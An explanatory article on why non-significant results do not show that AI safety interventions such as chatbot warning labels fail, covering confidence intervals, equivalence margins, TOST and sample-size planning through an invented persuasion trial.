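# Establishing that an AI safety intervention does not work with small human-subject studies

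## Why a non-significant result does not show that a protection fails

AI chatbots sometimes change people's opinions, and people sometimes follow a chatbot's advice when it is wrong. Some safety measures target the person rather than the AI system, including labels that tell readers a machine wrote a text, warnings that a chatbot may try to persuade them, and short lessons on the mistakes such systems make. Researchers test these measures in experiments with human participants, and several recent studies report that some of them do nothing. This is a null claim, meaning a claim that an intervention has no effect, or none large enough to matter. Null claims are harder to establish than they look, because they usually rest on a difference that is "not statistically significant", and a study that is too small tends to produce that result even when the protection works.

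### A trial of a warning

Researchers usually test a warning by randomly assigning people to two groups, or arms. They show one arm the warning before a conversation with a chatbot and otherwise treat both arms alike. Because assignment is random, the arms differ on average only in the warning, so the researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the warning once they have allowed for chance. A common outcome is the persuasion shift, the change in a person's attitude over the conversation, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

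In an invented trial, 200 people talk with a chatbot without any warning, and their attitudes move an average of 10 points towards the chatbot's position. Another 200 read a warning first, and their attitudes move an average of 9 points. The estimated benefit of the warning is therefore 1 point. Individual changes vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 25 points in each group.

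The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect when chance is the only source of error. For a difference between two averages, it equals the standard deviation times the square root of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the arms. Here it is 25 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −3.9 to 5.9 points. Across many valid studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way will contain the true effect.

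The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the warning had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. An estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 2.5 gives a p-value of about 0.69. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is far from significant.

Power, which researchers calculate before a study, is the probability of a significant result if the true effect is a given size. The invented trial has about 80% power if the warning removes 7 points, and about 52% if it removes 5. A standardised effect (d) is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which lets readers compare studies that use different scales. The observed difference of 1 point is a d of 0.04, while a warning that removed the chatbot's whole influence would have a d of 0.4. By a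 common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### What a p-value of 0.69 leaves open

This trial does not show that the warning is ineffective. The confidence interval ranges from an increase in persuasion of almost 4 points to a reduction of 5.9 points, which is more than half of the chatbot's 10-point effect.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) discuss nearly the same number in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They write that many authors take a p-value of 0.70 as evidence for no effect, when it shows only that zero is one of many effect sizes compatible with the data. One remedy they suggest is to also compute p-values for other effect sizes. The results for the invented trial are as follows.

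| Points of persuasion the warning truly removes | p-value for that hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 10 | below 0.001 |

A benefit of 2 points fits the data as well as no benefit. A benefit of 5 points fits less well, but its p-value is also above the usual threshold of 0.05. Anyone who accepts zero benefit because its p-value exceeds 0.05 should also accept, by the same reasoning, that the warning halves the chatbot's effect.

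Imprecise data make the problem worse. Suppose the researchers had recruited 20 people per arm and found the same averages. The standard error would be 7.9 points and the p-value 0.90, so the result would look even more like "no effect". Yet the interval would run from about −14.5 to 16.5 points, which includes an effect large enough to abolish the chatbot's influence. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, attributes this to the burden of proof in the ordinary test, which assumes a zero effect unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Imprecision therefore helps a researcher who hopes to show zero.

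*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note by two medical statisticians, is the classic warning against concluding from a non-significant result that a treatment has no effect. Its main example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

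### Three claims that one headline can carry

A headline such as "warnings do not protect people from chatbots" may mean that the warning has no effect, that its effect is too small to matter, or that it does not remove all of the harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the invented trial supports only the last.

Taken literally, "no effect" means an effect of exactly zero, and no study can show that. Lakens points out in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that even data from every person in the world would leave some small random difference between the groups. A study can rule out an effect of exactly zero, but that may be of little use. With 20,000 people per arm and the same averages, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 points and the p-value would be far below 0.001. That would show that the warning does something, but a reader might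 still think that reducing persuasion by a tenth is too little to matter.

"Too small to matter" is the claim that a company or a regulator can use. To make it, someone must state a margin, the smallest effect that would count as the intervention working, before the data come in. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out benefits as large as the margin. In the invented trial, the interval extends past 5 points but ends below 8, so the claim is available to a person who would dismiss anything under 8 points but not to one who would value the removal of 5. Lakens calls a result inconclusive when the data exclude neither zero nor the margin, and that is the right description for many small trials.

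There is already good evidence for the claim that the warning does not remove all of the harm. Warned participants still moved by 9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 and an interval from roughly 5.5 to 12.5, well above zero. A careful trial would add an arm that never uses the chatbot, in case attitudes drift between the two questionnaires for other reasons. But the claim is weak, because it would be true of both a useless warning and one that cuts the shift from 10 points to 5. Readers who take it to mean that the warning failed have moved from the weakest of these claims to the strongest without any new data.

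### How often researchers misread non-significance

Psychology has the fullest count of how often articles treat a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding interpreted it this way. About 5% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect, and none of the 599 specified the smallest effect of interest.

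The 81% is probably somewhat high. When an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers picked the most revealing one, which was very often the faulty one. They also counted past-tense remarks such as "there was no difference between the groups", which could be read as describing only the sample. Counting only statements about people in general gives an estimate of 58%. Earlier counts, which used other journals and rules, found 38%, 63% and 72%. The 72% comes from Aczel and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, also reanalysed the findings with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Fewer than 5% of the non-significant findings gave strong evidence for a zero effect.

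It is unclear whether the habit is becoming less common. Murphy and colleagues estimated the rate at 82% in 2009 and 78% in 2021. The difference was not significant, and its interval includes both a halving of the odds and an increase of more than a quarter.

Counting phrases does not show how many null claims the data could have supported, but Fitzgerald tested this by reanalysing data. Fitzgerald found 279 null claims in the abstracts of 158 articles in the five leading economics journals, whose referees are unusually demanding. Of these claims, 73% were flat statements that did not mention significance, effect size or lack of evidence. For 135 of the claims, public data allowed Fitzgerald to reproduce the estimates and test whether they could exclude an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 5 points in the invented trial, or a partial correlation of 0.1. These limits are lenient,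 since more than a quarter of all published estimates in economics fall below the second one. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates could not exclude effects of this size, depending on the measure and on how Fitzgerald averaged over claims and articles. In a survey of 62 researchers, the median respondent considered a failure rate of about 11 to 13% acceptable. An estimate that fails the test does not show that the effect exists, only that there were no grounds for ruling it out.

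Medicine and biology have the same problem. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) reviewed randomised trials in leading medical journals and found that misinterpretation of non-significant results was common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84% of such results in titles and 64% in abstracts were worded as "no effect", which suggests that the parts people read most are the least careful.

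How a non-significant result is presented makes some difference to how people read it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistics. In work with Australian students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

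Studies of people using AI are especially prone to this mistake because many of them are small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at venues such as CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median sample was 20 people and three quarters of the samples had 46 or fewer. *It makes you think* (2025), which tested "provocations" meant to restore critical thinking in people who work with AI, had 12 participants per condition. It reports 80% power only for an effect size of d = 1.2, while the observed effects were between 0.45 and 0.49, and it describes the study as underpowered. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of work on apologies by AI systems, lists low power behind non-significant results as one of the field's most prominent limitations.

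In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains of underpowered experiments and almost no preregistration, after reading hundreds of papers looking for methods to use in financial services. This is one practitioner's impression, not an audit, but it is consistent with the sample sizes. Standards are beginning to form. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that a large p-value does not indicate the absence of an effect, and asks researchers to report the confidence interval and the smallest effect the study had the power to detect.

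### What each mistake costs

A false null claim can lead people to discard a protection that works. Altman and Bland give the example of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials of such treatments had found a significant benefit, and doctors were slow to see the drug's value. When researchers pooled the trials, mortality was 22% lower with treatment. A run of non-significant trials of AI warnings could hide a benefit in the same way. Greenland and colleagues show that five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10, can be combined by a standard formula to give a p-value of 0.01.

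Wrongly concluding that a protection works also does harm. A company displays the warning, a regulator accepts it as protection, and users remain as easy to persuade as before, while everyone involved feels less need to look for something better. Researchers usually guard more strictly against this mistake, accepting a 5% chance of declaring an effect that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. As Fitzgerald notes, this treats a false positive as four times as serious as a false negative.

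The *Principles and Guidelines* set a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, with larger samples to match. Without the larger samples, the invented trial's chance of detecting a 5-point benefit would drop from about 52% to 21%. That drop may be acceptable in a study of whether AI makes people more productive. But when a warning adds only one line of text and guards against a serious harm, missing a real benefit could easily be worse than wrongly concluding that the warning works.

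## Choosing the smallest benefit that would count as working

A claim that a benefit is too small to matter depends on the margin, the smallest benefit that would count as working. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, gives the standard advice to justify the margin in advance on practical, clinical or economic grounds. The hard part is turning those grounds into a number. A wide margin makes it easy to declare that a warning fails, but a narrow one can make the claim impossible to establish with any small study.

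### Points, standard deviations and shares of the harm

In the invented trial, dividing a margin in points by the chatbot's 10-point shift gives the share of the harm removed, and dividing it by the standard deviation of 25 points gives d.

| Share of the shift removed | Points | d |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 37.5% | 3.75 | 0.15 |
| Half | 5 | 0.20 |
| All of it | 10 | 0.40 |

A d of 0.15 is more than a third of the chatbot's total effect on people's opinions here, although the usual convention classes it as less than small. A researcher who adopts it as the margin commits in advance to calling a warning ineffective even if it removes 35% of the harm. If the chatbot moved people by only 5 points, with the same standard deviation, the same d would be three quarters of the shift. A "medium" d of 0.5 would be 12.5 points, which no warning could reach merely by cancelling the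 chatbot's influence.

A margin set in standard deviations also depends on the sample. Suppose two teams both choose d = 0.15. One recruits people whose attitudes change by similar amounts, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so its margin is 2.25 points. The other has a more varied sample and a cruder questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so its margin is 5.25 points. A warning that removed 4 points would count as working in the first study but not in the second, partly because the second team's measurements were noisier.

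In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens therefore recommends setting the margin in raw units, and adds that a standardised margin slightly biases the test because the analyst has to convert it using the standard deviation observed in the same data. Standardised margins are still useful when the units mean little by themselves, as with an average of several seven-point ratings, or when studies used different scales. Even then, a researcher can use earlier data to convert the margin to points and fix that figure in advance.

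### Starting from the harm, the cost or a rival

The most direct way to set the smallest benefit is to decide what share of the harm a protection must remove. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings on 3,208 people and reports their effects as percentage reductions in the persuasion shift. Readers can compare such percentages across topics even when the chatbot was more persuasive on some than on others.

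Drug regulators have long faced a related question when deciding how much of an established drug's benefit a new drug may lose. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of a new clot-dissolving drug that had to match streptokinase. Pooled trials suggested that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. To be cautious, the regulator used the lower limit and allowed the new drug to lose at most half of it, which set the margin at 1.05 points. The same caution would tighten the margin for the warning. If an earlier study of 200 people had found the 10-point shift, its interval would run from about 6.5 to 13.5 points, and the margin would be half of the lower limit, or 3.3 points instead of 5.

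A threshold set as a share of an effect is easy to explain, but the choice of share needs a reason. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does not accept a fraction as a clinical justification unless someone has considered what losing that fraction means for patients. When a drug has a large effect, losing even a modest fraction of it can be serious. The same is true of persuasion. A quarter of a 40-point shift is 10 points, which few people would call negligible.

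Cost-benefit analysis can justify a margin by dividing the intervention's cost per person by the value of one unit of benefit. In one of Lakens's examples, a programme that discourages people from touching their faces costs $20 per person per year. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, the programme has to prevent at least half a day per person each year to be worth its price.

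Suppose preventing one point of persuasion in one person is worth $2. A course that takes $10 of each person's time would have to remove 5 points to break even. If a company spent $1 million writing, translating and checking a warning and showed it to 10 million users, the warning would cost 10 cents per user, plus perhaps another 10 cents for the user's attention. It would then pay for itself by removing a tenth of a point. If only 10,000 users saw the same warning, it would cost about $100 each and could never be worth it. A larger audience lowers the cost per person by spreading the fixed cost, but this helps the course much less because every learner still has to give up the time.

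This calculation depends on the $2 value placed on a point of attitude, which has no market price. It also depends on how long the protection lasts. A course that protected people through fifty conversations would need to remove only a tenth of a point in each. The cheaper a protection is, the harder it is to show that it is not worth having. If the warning did nothing, a trial would need about 770,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of a tenth of a point. No small study can show that such a warning is not worth its cost, though it may well show that the warning falls short of some larger benefit that a regulator wants.

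When a rival intervention exists, its effect gives a firmer number. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions cut a 12.6-point shift by about 6.8 points. A regulator who has room for only one notice can reasonably ask whether another notice comes close to that. But 6.8 points would be a poor margin for claiming that a notice does not work, because a notice that removed 5 points, or 40% of the shift, would count as not working. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency wants the margin to be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective. A rival's effect is best treated as an upper limit on the margin, and it is little help in setting the margin for a notice that could appear alongside the rival.

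### The smallest change that people notice

Medical researchers often look for the smallest change that a patient would notice. They measure people twice, ask whether they feel different, and take the average change among those who report a slight difference. In a study that Lakens describes, people completed a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart. Among those who said their mood had changed "a little", scores changed by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which suggests a margin of about 0.3 points.

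Using the smallest change a person would notice works well for symptoms, because treatment aims to improve the person's own experience. It works less well for persuasion, because a warning should arguably give most protection to people who don't notice their opinions drifting. Small shifts can also add up across an electorate. In addition, the method describes change in one person, while a trial estimates a difference between averages. A 2-point average benefit could mean 2 points for everyone, or 20 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. The European Medicines Agency expects an irrelevant difference to be smaller than the smallest important one, which again suggests using the noticeable change as an upper limit.

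### Starting from what a study can detect

When nobody has specified the smallest benefit that would matter, researchers sometimes base the margin on an earlier study's sample size. The best-known method, Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach, sets the margin at the effect that the earlier study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting. If a larger study rules out effects of that size, the earlier study was probably too small to reliably detect whatever effect remains plausible. The name refers to doubting a planet reported with a small telescope when a larger one finds nothing.

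That is a fair test of an earlier claim, and it leaves the new researchers little room to choose, but it is almost no help in judging whether a protection is worthwhile. Lakens calculates that an earlier study with 30 people per group gives a margin of d = 0.40. In the invented trial that is 10 points, the chatbot's entire influence. A replication that ruled out a benefit that large could be reported as showing that the warning had failed, when it had shown only that the warning does not eliminate persuasion. With 200 people per group in the earlier study, the margin would fall to about 3.8 points, and with 20,000 to about 0.4, although the harm would be the same in every case. A closely related method, which uses the smallest effect that could have reached significance in the earlier study, gives d = 0.40 for 50 people per group.

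Basing the margin on the study's budget has the same fault. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), a paper on testing whether two probability distributions are nearly the same, sets the margin at the smallest effect the test can detect with a chosen power, and describes the practice as widespread in psychology. Under this rule, a team that spends less on participants can dismiss a larger benefit. At 80% power, the invented trial would have a one-sided margin of 6.2 points (62% of the shift) with 200 people per arm, and 19.7 points (almost twice the shift) with 20 per arm.

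The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to acknowledge that a feasible trial cannot answer the question rather than adopt what it calls "an arbitrary achievable margin". A team should choose the margin before the sample size, then state how its budget limits what the study can show. If the warning had no effect, about 310 people per arm would give an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point benefit, and about 1,240 per arm would give the same chance of ruling out a 2.5-point benefit. A team that can afford only 310 per arm can still run the study, provided it does not describe the result as evidence against benefits smaller than 5 points.

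Readers often can't tell whether a team chose its margin or its sample size first. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited enough people to detect d = 0.15 and used the same figure as their margin. A team that started from a carefully chosen margin would produce the same match, so readers need the reason for choosing 0.15.

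### Ruling out a benefit, a harm or both

To show that a warning doesn't protect people, researchers only need to rule out a benefit, so one margin is enough. The FDA applies the same reasoning to new drugs, where the concern is only that the new drug is worse. A one-sided test also needs fewer people. In an example from Lakens, ruling out effects beyond 0.5 standard deviations in both directions takes 88 people per group for 90% power, while ruling them out in one direction takes 70.

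A one-sided test for the absence of a worthwhile benefit can show only that a warning does not help enough. A warning that made the chatbot more persuasive would easily pass this test, even though it did make a difference. Anyone who wants to claim that a warning leaves persuasion unchanged needs a margin on each side of zero.

The margins for benefit and harm need not be equal. A company might want a warning to reduce persuasion by at least 5 points before adding it, yet refuse to accept an increase of more than 2. For safety questions, the European Medicines Agency wants the margin justified by how much added risk would be acceptable, which can be much smaller than the hoped-for benefit. The invented trial could rule out neither a 5-point reduction in persuasion nor a 2-point increase. Its 90% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at 5% in each direction, runs from a 3.1-point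 increase to a 5.1-point reduction.

Some harms do not appear on the persuasion scale, whatever margin is chosen. For example, a warning might also make people distrust accurate information. Detecting that harm would require a separate outcome with its own margin.

### When the margin comes after the data

Suppose the researchers choose a margin only after seeing that their interval ends at 5.1 points. They call anything below 5.5 negligible and conclude that the warning does not work. Had the interval ended at 9, they could have chosen 9.5. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, examine this extreme case, in which researchers can always reach that conclusion, whether or not it is true. When the margin is unrelated to the data, the test keeps its 5% error rate, but in their simulations the rate rises as the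 margin becomes more closely tied to the data.

They argue that a valid test requires the margin to be independent of the data, which doesn't always mean setting it beforehand. They cite a trial of inhaled insulin whose sponsor had not specified a margin. The FDA's reviewer applied the usual margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of blood sugar, and accepted the result because the interval ended at 0.3. A margin set in advance can still be a poor one. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met such a margin, but the regulator's advisers later judged it too generous. Concerns about liver damage also contributed to the decision to refuse approval.

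The European Medicines Agency is stricter and strongly discourages setting the margin later, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not influence the choice. That seems the safer rule for AI warnings, which have no margin with decades of use behind it, as insulin does. Campbell and Gustafson also suggest that an independent party should set the margin, since researchers have an incentive to publish a clear result. A company that would prefer not to display a warning also has an incentive to conclude that the warning doesn't work.

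A partial remedy is to report the smallest margin that the data exclude and let readers apply their own threshold. In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) propose making this margin the main result, replacing the test against a fixed margin. At the 5% level, the reported margin will exceed the true effect in at least 95% of studies. A regulator can therefore calculate the loss a decision would cause if the true effect were as large as the reported margin, and the actual loss will exceed that amount in at most 5% of studies.

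Critics object that the data reject such a margin by construction, and that an identical second study would confirm it only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a number should be judged by how useful it is to the person deciding, and that decisions rarely depend on one fixed threshold. Their guarantee requires the researcher to fix the error level beforehand. Computing the bound at several levels and picking the most attractive one invalidates the guarantee, unless the researcher uses a more demanding method that Koobs and Koning develop for this purpose.

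A reader learns more from the bound than from a pass or a fail. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set a margin of 3.7 points in advance for a plain AI label, and their data excluded effects larger than 2.1 points, which is useful to a reader who finds 3.7 too lenient. But the bound cannot show that smaller effects are unimportant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models used as graders, handles this well by calling such figures "exclusion bounds" and treating a result as inconclusive when its bound is wider than any defensible margin. For the invented trial, the accurate conclusion is that the warning removes less than 5.1 points, about half of the shift.

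## Testing whether the effect is smaller than the margin

Researchers can rule out effects as large as the margin by running two ordinary one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin instead of against zero. This method, called TOST, comes from drug research, where companies use it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the formulas for psychology experiments, and they apply unchanged to an experiment on a warning about a chatbot.

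### The two tests, step by step

Unlike an ordinary test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, so imprecise data no longer help a researcher who hopes to show a null result. If δ is the warning's true benefit and m is the margin, the researcher tries to reject two hypotheses:

- δ ≤ −m, meaning that the warning increases persuasion by at least the margin
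- δ ≥ m, meaning that the warning reduces persuasion by at least the margin

For an observed benefit D with standard error SE, the test statistics are

t(lower) = (D + m) / SE and t(upper) = (D − m) / SE.

In a large sample, the researcher rejects the first hypothesis at the 5% level if t(lower) is at least 1.645, and the second if t(upper) is at most −1.645. In small samples, the cutoffs are slightly further from zero.

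In the invented trial, D is 1 point and SE is 2.5. With a margin of 5 points, t(lower) is 6/2.5 = 2.4, which gives p = 0.008, and t(upper) is −4/2.5 = −1.6, which gives p = 0.055. The data rule out a 5-point increase in persuasion but do not quite rule out a 5-point reduction. Both tests must succeed, so researchers usually report only the larger p-value, here 0.055. Someone who wants to show only that the warning does not help enough can skip the lower test.

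A confidence interval gives the same answer as the two tests. Rejecting δ ≥ m requires D + 1.645 × SE to be below m, and rejecting δ ≤ −m requires D − 1.645 × SE to be above −m. These are the ends of a 90% interval, which leaves 5% in each tail. Both tests therefore succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and m. In the invented trial, the interval runs from −3.1 to 5.1, so its upper end is 0.1 points above the margin.

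Running both tests at 5% keeps the chance of wrongly claiming that the effect is smaller than the margin at 5% or less, not 10%. A warning cannot both increase and reduce persuasion by 5 points or more, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and the researcher has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The claim also requires the other test to succeed, which can only lower the chance of error.

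Researchers who want a stricter test use a wider interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, fixed a margin of 0.4 standard deviations in advance and required the 95% interval to fall inside it, which amounts to testing at 2.5%. One of its intervals ran from −0.334 to 0.139 and passed. The paper reports another measurement as inconclusive because its interval was too wide to establish either an effect or its absence.

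Lakens also applies the method to a replication of a psychology experiment that had found that people who saw organic food made much harsher moral judgements. In the replication, 95 people in a control group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and 89 who saw organic food averaged 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 scale points, the two p-values were 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication excluded differences that large in either direction.

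### What the earlier attitude can add

The invented trial measured people's attitudes before they used the chatbot, and adjusting for those attitudes could settle whether the effect is smaller than 5 points. Earlier attitudes predict some of the variation in the outcome, and a regression that includes them removes that part. This multiplies the standard error by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the earlier attitude explains.

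If that share is 45%, the standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.85 points. If the estimate stays at 1 point, the 90% interval then runs from −2.1 to 4.1 points, which excludes a 5-point benefit (p = 0.016) but not a 2.5-point benefit. Without the adjustment, the trial would have needed about 364 people per arm instead of 200 to be this precise.

A share of 45% is generous for this trial because its outcome is the change in attitude, and subtracting the first score from the second already uses some of the information in the first. If opinions are equally spread before and after the conversation and the two measurements correlate at r, the earlier attitude explains (1 − r)/2 of the variance in the change. A correlation of 0.7 gives only 15%, which lowers the standard error to 2.3 and puts the end of the interval at 4.8 points, just inside the margin. The share can reach 45% if opinions bunch together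 after the conversation, for instance because people who start furthest from the chatbot's position move the most. Adjusting for the earlier attitude usually helps more in a trial that analyses only the final attitude, since a correlation of 0.67 is enough for the earlier attitude to explain 45% of the variance in the final one.

The adjustment takes little effort but is easy to misuse. Researchers have to take the earlier measurement before anyone sees the warning, because a later one might reflect the warning's effect. They also have to choose the adjustment, like the margin, before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try different predictors until the interval ended below 5 points.

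The margin should stay at 5 points after the adjustment. The remaining standard deviation is about 18.5 points, so a team that defined its margin as d = 0.2 and used this smaller number to calculate d would be testing against a margin of 3.7 points.

### Four possible results

An ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same data can each be significant or not, so there are four possible results. The table illustrates them with a margin of 5 points in each direction.

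| Invented result | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per arm, benefit of 1 point | −3.9 to 5.9 | −3.1 to 5.1 | Inconclusive |
| The same, adjusted for earlier attitudes | −2.6 to 4.6 | −2.1 to 4.1 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points and may be zero |
| 200 per arm, benefit of 7 points | 2.1 to 11.9 | 2.9 to 11.1 | The warning helps, perhaps by less than 5 points |
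| 20,000 per arm, benefit of 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 | The benefit is real but too small to matter |

The ordinary test uses the 95% interval to check whether the effect differs from zero, and the equivalence test uses the 90% interval to check whether it is smaller than the margin. With 20,000 people per arm, both tests succeed, which indicates that the warning has an effect but one smaller than the margin. A researcher who ran only the ordinary test would wrongly announce that the warning works, and one who ran only the equivalence test might wrongly announce that it has no effect.

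A sample does not have to be enormous to show both that a difference exists and that it is smaller than the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes does not alter people's mood. Average mood differs by 0.32 points between the groups, and the margin is 0.5. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, it runs from −0.498 to −0.142. This interval excludes zero, so the difference is clearly real, and it lies just inside the margin, so the equivalence test also succeeds (p = 0.048).

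Whether a real effect counts as too small to matter depends on the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports a difference of 0.21 standard deviations in one comparison with a placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.37, and the data excluded effects larger than 0.344. A reader with a margin of 0.4 would call this effect real but negligible, but the data can't establish that it is negligible at a margin of 0.3.

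The 7-point result is the easiest to overstate. It shows that the warning has an effect, and the estimate is above the margin, but the interval extends down to 2.1 points. To show that the benefit is at least 5 points, the whole interval would have to lie above 5. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) combine this check with the equivalence test in a procedure called three-sided testing, which examines whether an effect is meaningfully negative, meaningfully positive or practically zero. They report that the extra comparisons do not raise error rates or reduce power compared with TOST.

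A report of a successful equivalence test should give the margin along with the result, because "no meaningful effect" could mean an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations or one smaller than 0.9. It also helps to give enough decimal places to show that the interval lies inside the margin. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* offers a model paragraph in which the margin is 0.20 and the 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.20, but with this rounding a reader cannot tell whether the interval ends just inside the margin or just outside it.

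### How many people a null claim needs

Suppose the warning has no effect and the researchers want an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit as large as the margin. To rule it out, their estimate must fall at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the warning has no effect, 80% of estimates will be less than 0.84 standard errors above zero. The sample must therefore be large enough that the margin is at least 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49, standard errors.

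With n people per arm, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.49²/d², or about 12.4/d², where d is the margin in standard deviations.

Ruling out harm as well takes more people, because the study can then fail if the estimate happens to land too far in either direction. Keeping the total risk of failure at 20% means allowing only 10% in each direction, so 1.28 replaces 0.84. The formula becomes 2 × 2.93²/d², or about 17.1/d².

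| Margin (d) | Points in the invented trial | People per arm to rule out benefit and harm | People per arm to rule out benefit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 191 | 138 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 429 | 310 |
| 0.15 | 3.75 | 762 | 550 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,713 | 1,237 |

Exact calculations add about one person to the sample at the wider margins. For a margin of 0.5, Lakens gives 70 instead of 69. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, and Lakens expects that a margin of 0.1 will usually require pooling several studies.

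The invented trial, with 200 people per arm, was too small. Even if the warning did nothing, the trial had a 64% chance of ruling out a 5-point benefit and only a 28% chance of ruling out both a 5-point benefit and a 5-point harm. Adjusting for earlier attitudes would raise those chances to 85% and 71% if those attitudes explained 45% of the variance.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a true effect of exactly zero. A small benefit is harder to distinguish from one as large as the margin, so a study needs more people to rule out the larger benefit. If the warning truly removed 1 point, ruling out 5 points would take about 480 people per arm instead of 310. Similarly, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example where the sample needed for 90% power at a margin of 0.5 grows from 88 to 109 per group when the true effect is 0.1 instead of zero.

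Many user studies of AI are far smaller than any in the table. A study with 18 people per arm can exclude only large effects. If both arms had the same average, the 90% interval would extend 0.56 standard deviations either side of zero, or 14 points in the invented trial. The chatbot moved people by only 10 points, so the study could not rule out that the warning eliminates the chatbot's influence. Adjusting for earlier attitudes that explain 45% of the variance would narrow the interval to 10.5 points either side, which is still more than the chatbot's effect.

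Without that adjustment, the study could exclude a 5-point benefit only if the warned group happened to move about 9 points further than the unwarned group. It could never exclude both a 5-point benefit and a 5-point harm, because a 28-point interval cannot fit within a 10-point range.

Some researchers support a null claim by noting that their study had high power but found nothing significant. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) describes this reasoning as superseded by equivalence tests. In the invented trial, 393 people per arm would give 80% power to detect a 5-point benefit. If the trial found a benefit of 3 points (p = 0.09), the result would not be significant, but the 90% interval would extend to 5.9 points, so the trial would not have excluded the 5-point benefit it was designed to detect.

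### What stretches a small sample and what shrinks it

Having each person discuss several topics, always with the warning or always without it, is often a cheaper way to reduce the standard error than recruiting more people. It helps less when a person's shifts are similar across topics. If those shifts correlate at 0.3, averaging four conversations per person lowers the standard error in the invented trial from 2.5 to 1.7 points, and averaging ten lowers it to 1.5. Further conversations help very little because some people are more persuadable than others on every topic, and only recruiting more people averages out those differences.

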